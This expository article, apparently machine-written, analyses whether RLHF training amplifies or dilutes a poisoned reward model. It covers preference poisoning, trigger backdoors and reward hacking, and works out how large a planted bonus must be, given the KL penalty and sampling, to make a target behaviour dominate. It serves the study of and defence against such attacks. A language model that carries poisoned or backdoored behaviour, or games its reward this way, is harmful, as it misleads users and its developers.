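# Whether policy optimization amplifies or dilutes a corrupted reward model

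## How does a corrupted reward model reach a language model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better, use them to train a second model that scores any answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the core of the method as optimizing a stand-in for human preferences, with a term that limits how far the model may drift. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used RLHF for their own models. The judgements often come from hired annotators or public datasets, so an outsider may be able to tamper with them. Tampering changes the scores, but it is less obvious whether it changes what the language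 model writes, because another stage of training lies in between.

### From preference pairs to scores

A freshly pretrained language model only continues text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on prompts paired with good answers until it replies like an assistant. Next they gather preference pairs: for a prompt x, an annotator sees two responses and marks one, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. From these pairs they train the reward model r, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Most pipelines assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which gives the probability that an annotator picks y⁺ as

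$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over the dataset. A score gap of 0 corresponds to a coin flip and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response. Only gaps count. Adding 10 points to every response for a prompt would leave the loss exactly where it was.

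Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to slip praise for a certain company into its answers (the target behaviour). The clean dataset has 40,000 pairs, and in only 100 of them does exactly one response praise the company. Annotators preferred the praising response in 50 of those. The attacker adds 1,000 pairs in which the praising response always wins, a poison rate (the attacker's share of all pairs) of about 2.4%. Praise now wins 1,050 comparisons and loses 50, which is odds of 21 to 1. If the responses are otherwise equally good, the Bradley-Terry fit gives praise an extra score of ln 21, or about 3.0, called the poison bonus and written Δ. At worst, this bonus makes the reward model wrong on the 50 clean pairs where praise lost. That is one pair in 800, too few to notice in a test of overall accuracy. The attack works because the poisoned pairs far outnumber the few clean pairs that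 show whether annotators prefer praise for the company.

Real reward models are neural networks with no separate setting for company praise, but measurements show much the same pattern. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, found that accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72% while the reward model's preference for planted replies over the original winners rose from 22% to 88%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, flipped existing labels without adding any data. They chose to promote the response that a clean reward model ranked lowest. In a dataset of about 30,000 safety comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels made the reward model rank that response above the others every time, with minimal loss of test accuracy. The dataset made the attack easier because it repeats a fairly small set of prompts and responses,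 so the attacker could flip many near-copies of the same comparison. They ran the language-model experiment only once because of the computing it required.

### Noise, accidents and attacks

Annotators also misread, misclick and disagree. If 5% of labels flip at random, a true reward gap of 2 shrinks to about 1.7, so the reward model separates responses less sharply overall but does not learn to favour praise of the company. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, give a formula that helps explain why targeted flips have a different effect. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, flipping one label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector, namely the difference between the features of the two responses. An attacker can choose pairs whose vectors point the same way so that the shifts add up, whereas random flips are not coordinated.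 In a neural network the vectors change during training, so the formula helps explain the mechanism but does not predict how many flips a real attack needs.

A reward model can also be consistently biased by accident, for example by overrating long answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) compares such a flawed reward with the true one and classifies the errors by their effect during training. Some do harm, some make almost no difference, and some speed up the improvement in true reward by steering the model away from mediocre answers it would otherwise settle on. The mathematics does not depend on where an error came from, so it also covers planted errors. An attacker, however, can choose which outputs the error favours.

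Some attacks use a trigger, a word or phrase in the prompt that switches the bonus on. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied such an attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, whereas Baumgärtner and colleagues used no trigger and wanted their target behaviour on ordinary prompts. A trigger helps hide the attack, because the finished model behaves normally for everyone who does not know it. But the trigger must also appear in prompts during the last stage of training. Otherwise the reward model never gives the bonus, and the language model cannot learn the behaviour from it. Rando and Tramèr therefore assume that developers reuse the poisoned prompts in that stage.

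### What the optimizers maximize

In that last stage the language model goes by the name of policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The copy of it from before this stage is the reference policy, π_ref. Developers usually want high reward without too large a departure from the reference, and they measure the departure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

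It is zero when the two distributions agree. Raising a behaviour from 1% of responses to 2%, and changing nothing else, costs about 0.004. Raising it from 1% to 50% costs about 1.6, some four hundred times as much. The usual goal of RLHF is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the weight β sets how heavily the KL penalty counts.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works toward this goal in small steps. For each sampled response it estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the response scored than a baseline. With an expected score of 1, a response that scores 3 has an advantage of 2, and the update makes it more likely; a response that scores below the baseline becomes less likely. PPO gets its baseline from an extra network, the critic, which learns to predict scores. Each update maximizes the average of

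$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where ρ is the new probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) divided by its old probability. With ε = 0.2, PPO gains nothing from pushing a good token's ratio above 1.2 in one update. The KL penalty usually enters as a deduction from the reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and sets

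$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The rest of the objective, given in full in *SVoT* (2026), is PPO's clipped expression using this advantage, minus a separate KL term. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning because many developers use it with rule-based rewards, such as a check of whether a mathematical answer is correct. That holds only when no learned reward model supplies the scores. *OR Else* (2026) defines the group advantage on reward-model scores, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which describes an attack on image generators, treats GRPO as one of the routes from poisoned preferences to the generator.

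Best-of-n sampling has the simplest objective. Draw n responses from the policy and keep

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \le n}\, r(x,y_i).$$

This method has no β, so n alone controls how strongly selection favours responses that the reward model scores highly. A developer can apply the selection to each user request, or can fine-tune the model on the selected responses and then repeat the process.

### Preference is not yet behaviour

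Whether an attack has worked depends on the base rate p, the probability that the policy shows the target behaviour before optimization. Optimization amplifies the corruption if the behaviour's frequency rises above p, and dilutes the corruption if the frequency stays near p even though the reward model scores the behaviour higher. Studies of these attacks report three easily confused figures: the poison rate, the reward model's preference for the target behaviour (how often it ranks that behaviour above an alternative), and the attack success rate (the share of test prompts on which the trained policy shows the behaviour).

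In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models favoured planted responses in nearly all poisoned training pairs but expressed the planted view much less often on new prompts. The experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy itself to give preferred responses higher probability relative to rejected ones. The poison rate was 10%, and the planted preferred responses expressed a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for. After training, two models gave the planted response a higher probability than its rival in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs. On new prompts about AI, they expressed the negative view 30% and 7% of the time, up from 1% for both, which is amplification by the definition above. Part of the gap between these rates and the preference figures must come from comparing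 training pairs with unseen prompts. The rest plausibly arises because a preference is relative, so a response can be a hundred times likelier than its rival and still have a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing.

Using a separate reward model creates even more ways for the corruption to be lost before it affects the policy. The reward model scores only what the policy samples, so a bonus of 3 on answers that never come up changes nothing. When such an answer does come up, its bonus competes with ordinary differences in quality between responses, and the KL penalty discourages any shift away from the reference. Training may also end before a rare behaviour has become more common. Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for poisoned DPO in a simplified setting, but they do not extend it to policies trained on a poisoned reward model, because the result may depend on the optimizer, the KL penalty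 and the kind of policy.

Sanderson and colleagues saw corruption disappear in this way when they flipped the labels on up to 5% of preference pairs, all with a trigger in the prompt, so that the reward model would favour harmful answers. The policy that PPO trained on those scores gave almost no harmful answers. Poisoning the fine-tuning data alone failed too. Altering 2% of the refusal examples made the fine-tuned model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that carried the trigger, but PPO with a clean reward model brought this back to almost zero. With both kinds of poisoning, the attack largely succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. A likely reason for the success is that the poisoned fine-tuning gave PPO plenty of harmful answers to reward. This combined result doesn't fit the definition of either amplification or dilution well,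 because the base rate of harmful answers on triggered prompts was already above 90% when PPO began, and the corrupted reward preserved a behaviour that clean training would have removed.

Success rates are also hard to compare across papers. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers and counted the harmful ones, whereas Wu and colleagues counted how often the policy chose one particular response.

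Those who expect amplification point out that optimization searches for high scores, whether or not they are deserved. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring, is the familiar accidental case. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe their poison as a deliberately planted shortcut of this kind, and in most of their experiments the target behaviour grew more common over repeated rounds of best-of-n training. In a starker example from Wu and colleagues, the target response had a base rate below 1%, but after RLHF the policy chose it 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

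Others expect dilution because a policy samples only a small fraction of its possible outputs. Training cannot reinforce an answer the policy has not sampled, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that rarely shows the target behaviour. Rando and Tramèr found that reward models are easy to poison but that the poison is surprisingly hard to pass on to the policy. They suggest that RLHF tolerates poison partly because it already has to tolerate disagreement between annotators. Both sides agree that a positive Δ always pushes the policy towards the target behaviour, but they disagree about how strong the push is after accounting for β, p and the number of samples. The KL penalty is the easiest of these factors to study alone, because there is an exact formula for the optimal policy under it if we ignore the limits of sampling.

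## What would a perfect optimizer with a KL penalty do with a poisoned reward?

A perfect optimizer would find the best policy for the usual RLHF objective, however rare the responses it had to discover. Real training falls short, but the ideal case shows which policy is best under the reward and KL penalty combined.

### The tilted policy

For a single prompt, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Add a constant c (a Lagrange multiplier) that keeps the total at 1, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

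$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+c=0.$$

Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. One extra point of reward multiplies that factor by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by 22,000 at β = 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) also state in *The Tilted Sampling Problem* that any other policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β times KL(π‖π*).

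Now let the corrupted reward model add a bonus Δ to every response that shows the target behaviour. Each of those responses gains the same factor, exp(Δ/β), and the others gain nothing. If the behaviour makes up a share q of outputs under the clean optimum and a share q′ under the poisoned one, then

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

This holds whatever the clean scores are. In the simplest case, the clean scores are distributed the same way with and without the behaviour, so the clean optimum shows it at the base rate p. The behaviour then appears in more than half of the outputs once Δ exceeds roughly β ln(1/p). This is because raising its probability from p to nearly 1 adds about ln(1/p) to the KL divergence, and so about β ln(1/p) to the penalty, while the reward gained is Δ.

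With a base rate of one in a thousand and a bonus of 1, the behaviour appears in about 0.7% of outputs at β = 0.5, which few developers would notice. It appears in 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. The threshold is near β = 0.145. The company-praise attack described earlier had a bonus of ln 21, so it multiplies the odds of praise by 21^(1/β). At the same base rate, praise appears in 2% of outputs at β = 1 and 31% at β = 0.5.

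The bonus an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. If the base rate is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the attacker needs only twice the bonus. At β = 0.01, a bonus of 1 is enough to make a response with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ dominant, although no training run would ever sample it. The developer is safe only if the base rate is exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the KL penalty prevents the optimizer from giving any probability to a response that the reference policy can never produce. Language models normally give every string some positive probability, so this exception rarely helps unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling.

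### Competition from better answers

The formula compares the poisoned optimum with the clean optimum, which may itself be far from the reference. Suppose that 0.1% of the reference model's responses show the target behaviour and score 1 because of the bonus, 10% are excellent and score 2, and the rest score 0. At β = 0.5, the behaviour appears in 0.12% of outputs, slightly above its base rate. At β = 0.2 it falls to 0.007%, and at β = 0.1 to less than one output in two million. At that last setting, the bonus still multiplies the behaviour's odds by 22,000, but without it the behaviour would appear in only two of every hundred billion outputs. In this example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 makes a perfect optimizer dilute the poison.

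This happens only if the target behaviour rules out the best answers. An excellent answer can praise a company as easily as a poor one can, so some praising responses would score 3 and the simple threshold would apply again. But a harmful answer to a dangerous request cannot also be the refusal that a clean reward model would score highest, so the attacker needs a bonus larger than the difference between their scores.

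If clean pairs contradict the planted ones, the Bradley-Terry fit gives a finite bonus Δ, as with ln 21. If none do, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, and only the length of training and the capacity of the network limit Δ. Trigger attacks fall in the second case because clean data do not contain the trigger.

When the bonus for the target behaviour is moderate, relaxing the KL penalty can improve true quality at first and then reduce it. Suppose excellent answers in the example score only 0.5, while the target behaviour scores 1 despite a true value of −1. The average true reward is about 0.05 under the reference policy. It rises to 0.11 at β = 0.5 and 0.20 at β = 0.2, then falls to −0.39 at β = 0.1. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this turning point the hacking threshold. Before it, a developer who relaxes the penalty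 and measures quality sees only gains. They also explain that nobody can sample exactly from the tilted policy, because choosing even one token would require a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

### Weak penalties and recipes without one

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh show that as β approaches zero, the tilted policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. If several tie, it divides its probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. When β is small, a tiny bonus can break a tie. If the best praising answer and the best plain answer are otherwise equally good, a bonus of 0.01 for praise multiplies the odds of praise by about 22,000 at β = 0.001.

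A real network can depart from the exact optimum when β is small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the network cannot represent the tilted distribution, a small β pushes it toward a few high-scoring outputs, because a model that writes token by token can easily concentrate on one sequence. Those outputs need not include the poisoned ones, even if poisoned outputs would dominate the exact optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward itself. On that account, the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse and has to be tuned.

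Developers can also weaken the penalty without changing β, by resetting the reference policy to the current one partway through training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if each round reaches its optimum, the policy after round i is the one that a penalty of β/i would give against the original reference, because the tilts multiply. In the running example with β = 0.5, the target behaviour appears in 0.7% of outputs after the first round, then in 5%, 29%, 75% and 96% after the next four. With ordinary reward models, resets worked better in the paper's experiments than a weaker penalty from the start, so developers have a good reason to use them.

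Some recipes omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because a policy and a reference model together did not fit into the memory of two GPUs. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports larger gains on the MATH benchmark without the penalty, although the penalty preserved calibration and factuality. *ARMOR* (2026) found that penalties stabilized training only by restricting the policy so tightly that it could not explore. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, kept β = 0.04 for its GRPO baseline because, when rewards were sparse, the error rose during training without the penalty. That penalty measures the distance from the policy that produced the latest samples, so it limits each step but does not keep the policy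 close to where it began.

Poisoned preferences are dangerous when a weak penalty is combined with a learned score. *DAPO* avoids this combination by replacing the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains policies on scores from a language model judge, by default with no KL term. One experiment added the penalty at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but every policy still exploited the judge to a similar degree, according to a stronger judge not used in training. The training judge's flaws were accidental, but the result fits the threshold. Against a flaw worth one point, a β of 0.1 holds back only behaviour rarer than about one in 22,000.

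### Catastrophic Goodhart

So far the reward error has had a fixed size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors that can be arbitrarily large. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. Their results depend on how quickly extreme errors become rare under the reference policy. The error's tail is light if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

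With a heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves any average reward you like at a KL as close to zero as you like. Such a policy leaves almost all outputs alone but raises the probability of scoring above some very high t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ and c is 10 points. With t = 1,000, the policy must raise a one-in-a-billion event to 1%, at a KL of about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it raises a far rarer event to one in 100,000, and the KL falls to 0.0003 for the same or a better reward gain. If the tail shrinks like e⁻ᵗ instead, the KL stays near 10 however large t is.

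If the utility has a light tail, these policies gain essentially no true utility over the reference, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the tilted policy also fails here, because Z is infinite for every β. Kwa and colleagues do not predict that training must produce these policies. They are one family among many with high reward, and which one training reaches depends on its dynamics.

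This failure cannot occur when the tails are light, because a bounded KL then allows only a bounded gain in reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the error is also independent of the utility, and utility has no upper limit, the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero, so a developer could weaken the penalty and expect better answers.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a Pythia 1.4B-based model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches extreme values, they also searched for token sequences with very high reward. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of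 0.33 for Llama's own text, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, a very poor trade for an optimizer. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed total reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

### What targeted corruption changes

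A planted bonus of fixed size does not turn a light tail into a heavy one, so it does not cause catastrophic Goodhart, and the measurements above would probably miss it. Among 16,000 sampled responses, a behaviour with a base rate of one in a thousand would appear about 16 times. A bonus of one point on each of those scores would not visibly change a plot of the tail.

Poisoning can violate the other assumption, that the error is independent of utility. An attacker chooses which responses receive the error, and if those responses are harmful, the error is largest where utility is low. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds even for ordinary reward models. They use its failure to explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) saw true quality fall under heavy optimization even though reward models seem to have light tails. They also give an example in which the error averages zero at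 every level of utility but varies only among mediocre responses. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the utility of the top scorers stops growing.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had separated a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They too assumed independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. They model optimization as keeping only responses whose reward exceeds a rising threshold m. If utility and error follow a joint normal distribution with variances a and b and covariance c, the average utility of the surviving responses is approximately

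$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

They require the utility to vary more than the error, a > b, which keeps the fraction positive, so utility keeps rising. An attacker has no reason to meet that condition. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of reward lowers utility by a quarter of a point, even without a heavy tail. In their heavy-tailed example, the error tends to be large where utility is small, and utility sinks to its minimum. A lighter tail makes utility fall faster in this case, the reverse of the pattern under independence. They note that their analysis leaves out malicious players.

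Even when the error is independent of the utility V, the guarantee may not cover everything the developer cares about. If praise for the company is unrelated to the quality measured by V, weakening the penalty improves quality but also puts the praise into nearly every answer. A developer who counts unwanted advertising as a loss of utility has to include it in V, and then the error and the utility are no longer independent.

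Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL near a target, which limits how often the rewarded behaviour can occur, however large the bonus. From a base rate of one in a thousand, a KL of 1 allows the behaviour in at most 22% of outputs, and a KL of 6.9 allows it in all of them. But the target usually applies to the average over prompts. If a trigger appears in 1% of training prompts, producing the behaviour every time on those prompts adds only 0.07 to the average. With a fixed β, the optimum for each prompt doesn't depend on how rare that kind of prompt is.

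### Why a small average error is not enough

If the poisoned reward is close to the clean one on average, one might hope that the two tilted policies are close as well. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove a bound of this kind, for a problem in which a learner must sample from a tilted policy without knowing the reward. Let f and g be two rewards with tilted policies π_f and π_g, and suppose that f is never lower than g by more than M. In the notation used here, the KL divergence between the policies, in either direction, is at most

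$$\frac{1}{2\beta^2}\,e^{M/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\big[(f-g)^2\big].$$

The last factor is the squared difference between the rewards, averaged over the first policy's outputs. The bound is a strong guarantee when errors are small and spread over all responses, because halving the errors reduces it by more than a factor of four. However, the exponential factor depends on the largest error.

Let f be the clean reward and g the poisoned one. Suppose the clean scores are tied, and the base rate and bonus are the same as in the running example. Then the average squared difference between f and g is only 0.001, and M equals 1.

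| β | Outputs with target behaviour | Actual KL from clean policy | Upper bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 | 1,100 |

The bound is informative at β = 0.5 but useless at β = 0.1. Swapping the two rewards removes the exponential factor, because the poisoned reward is never below the clean one, and lowers the bound at β = 0.1 to 48. But the average is then over the poisoned policy's outputs, so calculating it requires knowing how often that policy shows the target behaviour, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

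The same average squared error has a much smaller effect when it is spread over all responses. If the reward is off by 0.032, up or down, on every response, the average squared error is still 0.001, so a test that reports only that average gives the same result as for the concentrated bonus. But at β = 0.1, the spread-out error changes the relative odds of any two responses by a factor of at most 1.9, compared with 22,000 for the concentrated bonus.

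### A steeper penalty

The KL penalty lets rare behaviour through because its cost grows with the logarithm of how much more likely the behaviour has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence instead,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right],$$

which grows with the probability ratio itself. Raising a behaviour from one in a thousand to one in two costs a KL of 2.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 249. From one in a million, the costs are 6.2 and about 250,000.

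Laidlaw and colleagues study a proxy reward that has correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with lower true reward than the reference policy. They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Maximizing this bound is equivalent to maximizing the expected proxy reward minus λ√χ², where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference, λ = σ√(1−r²), and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Any policy that scores higher than the reference on this objective also has higher true reward.

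Under this penalty, if scores are otherwise tied, shifting outputs toward the target behaviour raises the objective only when the planted bonus Δ exceeds about λ/√p. For a base rate p of one in a thousand, the bonus must be more than 32 times λ, whereas 6.9 times β is enough under the KL penalty. For one in a million, the figures are 1,000 and 14. The behaviour's rarity therefore protects the developer far better than it does under the KL penalty. The cut-off is less sharp when ordinary differences in quality have already moved the policy, because the square root means a further small shift adds less penalty.

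The difficulty is choosing λ. If the reward equals the true reward plus an unrelated planted bonus, the formula gives λ = Δ√(p(1−p)), and the penalty for shifting toward the behaviour exactly cancels the gain. But with a bonus of 1 and true rewards whose standard deviation is also 1, the correlation r is 0.9995. A developer who rounded that to 1 would set λ to zero and have no protection. Ordinary reward models are much noisier, which happens to help. With r = 0.7 and σ = 1, the bonus would have to exceed about 23 for the gain to outweigh the penalty.

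A steeper penalty also blocks rare behaviour that the developer wants. *CARE-RFT* argues that the KL penalty already overwhelms the reward on tokens that are improbable under the reference model, and new ways of reasoning may depend on those tokens. Chi-squared would penalize them far more.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that a chi-squared penalty had a modest advantage over a KL penalty on language models. They optimized a policy against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward, with five training runs per setting. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The last two differ by less than the spread between KL runs, so most of the benefit came from having any penalty, though chi-squared gave steadier results. The errors in the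 small reward model were accidental, and both penalty figures are for the coefficient that gave the best true reward. A developer who does not know about a planted bonus cannot choose the coefficient that way, because the attacker has hidden the true reward.

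## Can training find the poisoned behaviour if the model rarely produces it?

A perfect optimizer accounts for every possible response, even one the model would almost never write. PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, so they learn only from responses that the current policy samples. The success of an attack on a rare behaviour therefore depends on how many responses the policy samples as well as on the size of the bonus.

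If a share p of responses show the target behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Base rate | 200 samples | 2,000 samples | 40,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 18% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 4% |

The right-hand column applies to a developer who samples one response for each of 40,000 prompts. In a trigger attack, however, the bonus applies only when the prompt contains the trigger. If the developer reuses the poisoned prompts, about 2,000 of those samples can receive the bonus at a 5% poison rate, and about 200 at a 0.5% rate.

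### Why one sighting is not enough

A language model turns internal scores called logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. In the simplest policy, every response y has its own logit f_y, which training can adjust freely. Differentiating the expected reward then gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial f_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}[r]\big)=\pi(y)\,A(y).$$

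The gradient on a response is its advantage multiplied by its probability. When training uses samples, a rare response gets a full-sized update each time it is sampled, but a response with a probability of one in a thousand is sampled only once in a thousand draws on average.

Suppose a corrupted reward model gives a bonus of 1 to a single response that the model initially produces one time in a thousand, and scores the many other responses equally. With exact gradients and very small steps, the probability of the rewarded response grows at the rate Δp²(1−p)², where Δ is the bonus and p is the current probability. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 905 units of training time (the learning rate times the number of steps), and reaching 50% takes only another 108. After 800 units the probability is still about 0.5%, so a developer who stopped there would see very little of the poisoned behaviour.

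The wait before training finds the behaviour is roughly 1/(pΔ), so lowering the base rate p from one in a thousand to one in a million makes it a thousand times longer. Under the exact KL optimum, the same change only doubles the bonus that the attacker needs. This is the main reason that the result of a training run can differ from that optimum.

PPO's clipping allows a rough estimate of how many samples training needs to make a rare behaviour common. Suppose the behaviour depends on one token with a probability of one in a thousand, and each time the policy samples that token, its probability rises by 20%, the largest increase that PPO's objective rewards in one update when ε = 0.2. The policy must sample the token 34 times to raise its probability to about 50%. On average, the first occurrence takes 1,000 samples, the second takes another 833, and all 34 take about 6,000. That is three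 times the number of triggered prompts in the 5% example. A real run can be faster, because clipping doesn't strictly prevent larger increases and learning on one prompt affects others. It can also be much slower if the learning rate is small.

### A guarantee for very rare errors

Shang and colleagues analyse a more general policy, in which responses can resemble one another. Each response has a feature vector φ(y), a list of numbers that describes it, and its logit is the inner product of this vector with the policy's parameters θ. They assume a single prompt, a finite set of responses, rewards between −1 and 1, no KL penalty, and exact gradients with infinitely small steps. The logit of y then changes at the rate

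$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta_t\rangle=\pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

The term before the sum is the response's own contribution, which shrinks as its probability falls, as in the simple case. The sum contains the contributions of all other responses. A common response with a positive advantage raises the logits of responses that resemble it and lowers the logits of those whose features point the opposite way.

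From this they derive a guarantee about errors on improbable responses. Take two copies of a model and train them on two rewards that differ by at most Δ, and only on a set of responses with total initial probability p. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector. If

$$p\;\le\;\frac{2\delta}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

then up to time T the two policies never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any set of responses. For a poisoning attack, the two rewards are the clean and the corrupted one, and the set is the target behaviour. If the behaviour is rare enough, training on the corrupted reward gives almost the same policy as training on the clean one. This holds even though exact gradients take every response into account, however improbable, so the failure of rare poison is more than bad luck in sampling.

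The guarantee weakens exponentially with training time for two reasons. Under the assumptions, the probability of the affected responses can grow by a factor of at most exp(4B²T) by time T. Any gap between the two sets of parameters also changes later gradients, which can widen the gap by a factor of up to exp(6B²T). Multiplying these factors gives the 10 in the exponent. With B = 1, a bonus of 1 and a tolerance δ of one percentage point, the initial probability of the behaviour can be as high as one in 7,400 if training stops at T = 0.5, but only one in 1.1 million if it continues to T = 1.

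These worst-case figures are extremely cautious. For the earlier example with a base rate of one in a thousand, the formula guarantees a difference below one percentage point for only 0.3 units of training time, but the actual policies take about 910 units to differ by that much. The target's probability can still rise quickly when responses share features. A common, high-scoring response that resembles the target can raise the target's logit at a steady rate, and the target's probability then grows exponentially even if the reward model is clean. Once the behaviour is common enough to be sampled often, the bonus drives the rest of the increase.

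The result doesn't contradict exponential tilting, because it covers only a limited training time. It also doesn't account for how learning on one prompt changes a language model's answers to others, which matters because these models train on many prompts at once.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, and each refusal scores 0.8. Another 9.9% of its replies are useless and score −1. The remaining 0.1% are the harmful answers the attacker wants, which would also score −1 under a clean reward model. The average score is about 0.62.

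If the poison raises the reward for harmful answers to 0.5, they still score below average, so their advantage is negative and training makes them less likely. Shang and colleagues call this kind of error benign, along with errors on responses too improbable to affect training. If the poison raises the reward for harmful answers to 1, above the reward for refusals, the error is benign only while those answers stay rare. It can be harmful because a policy that maximizes this reward will give harmful answers.

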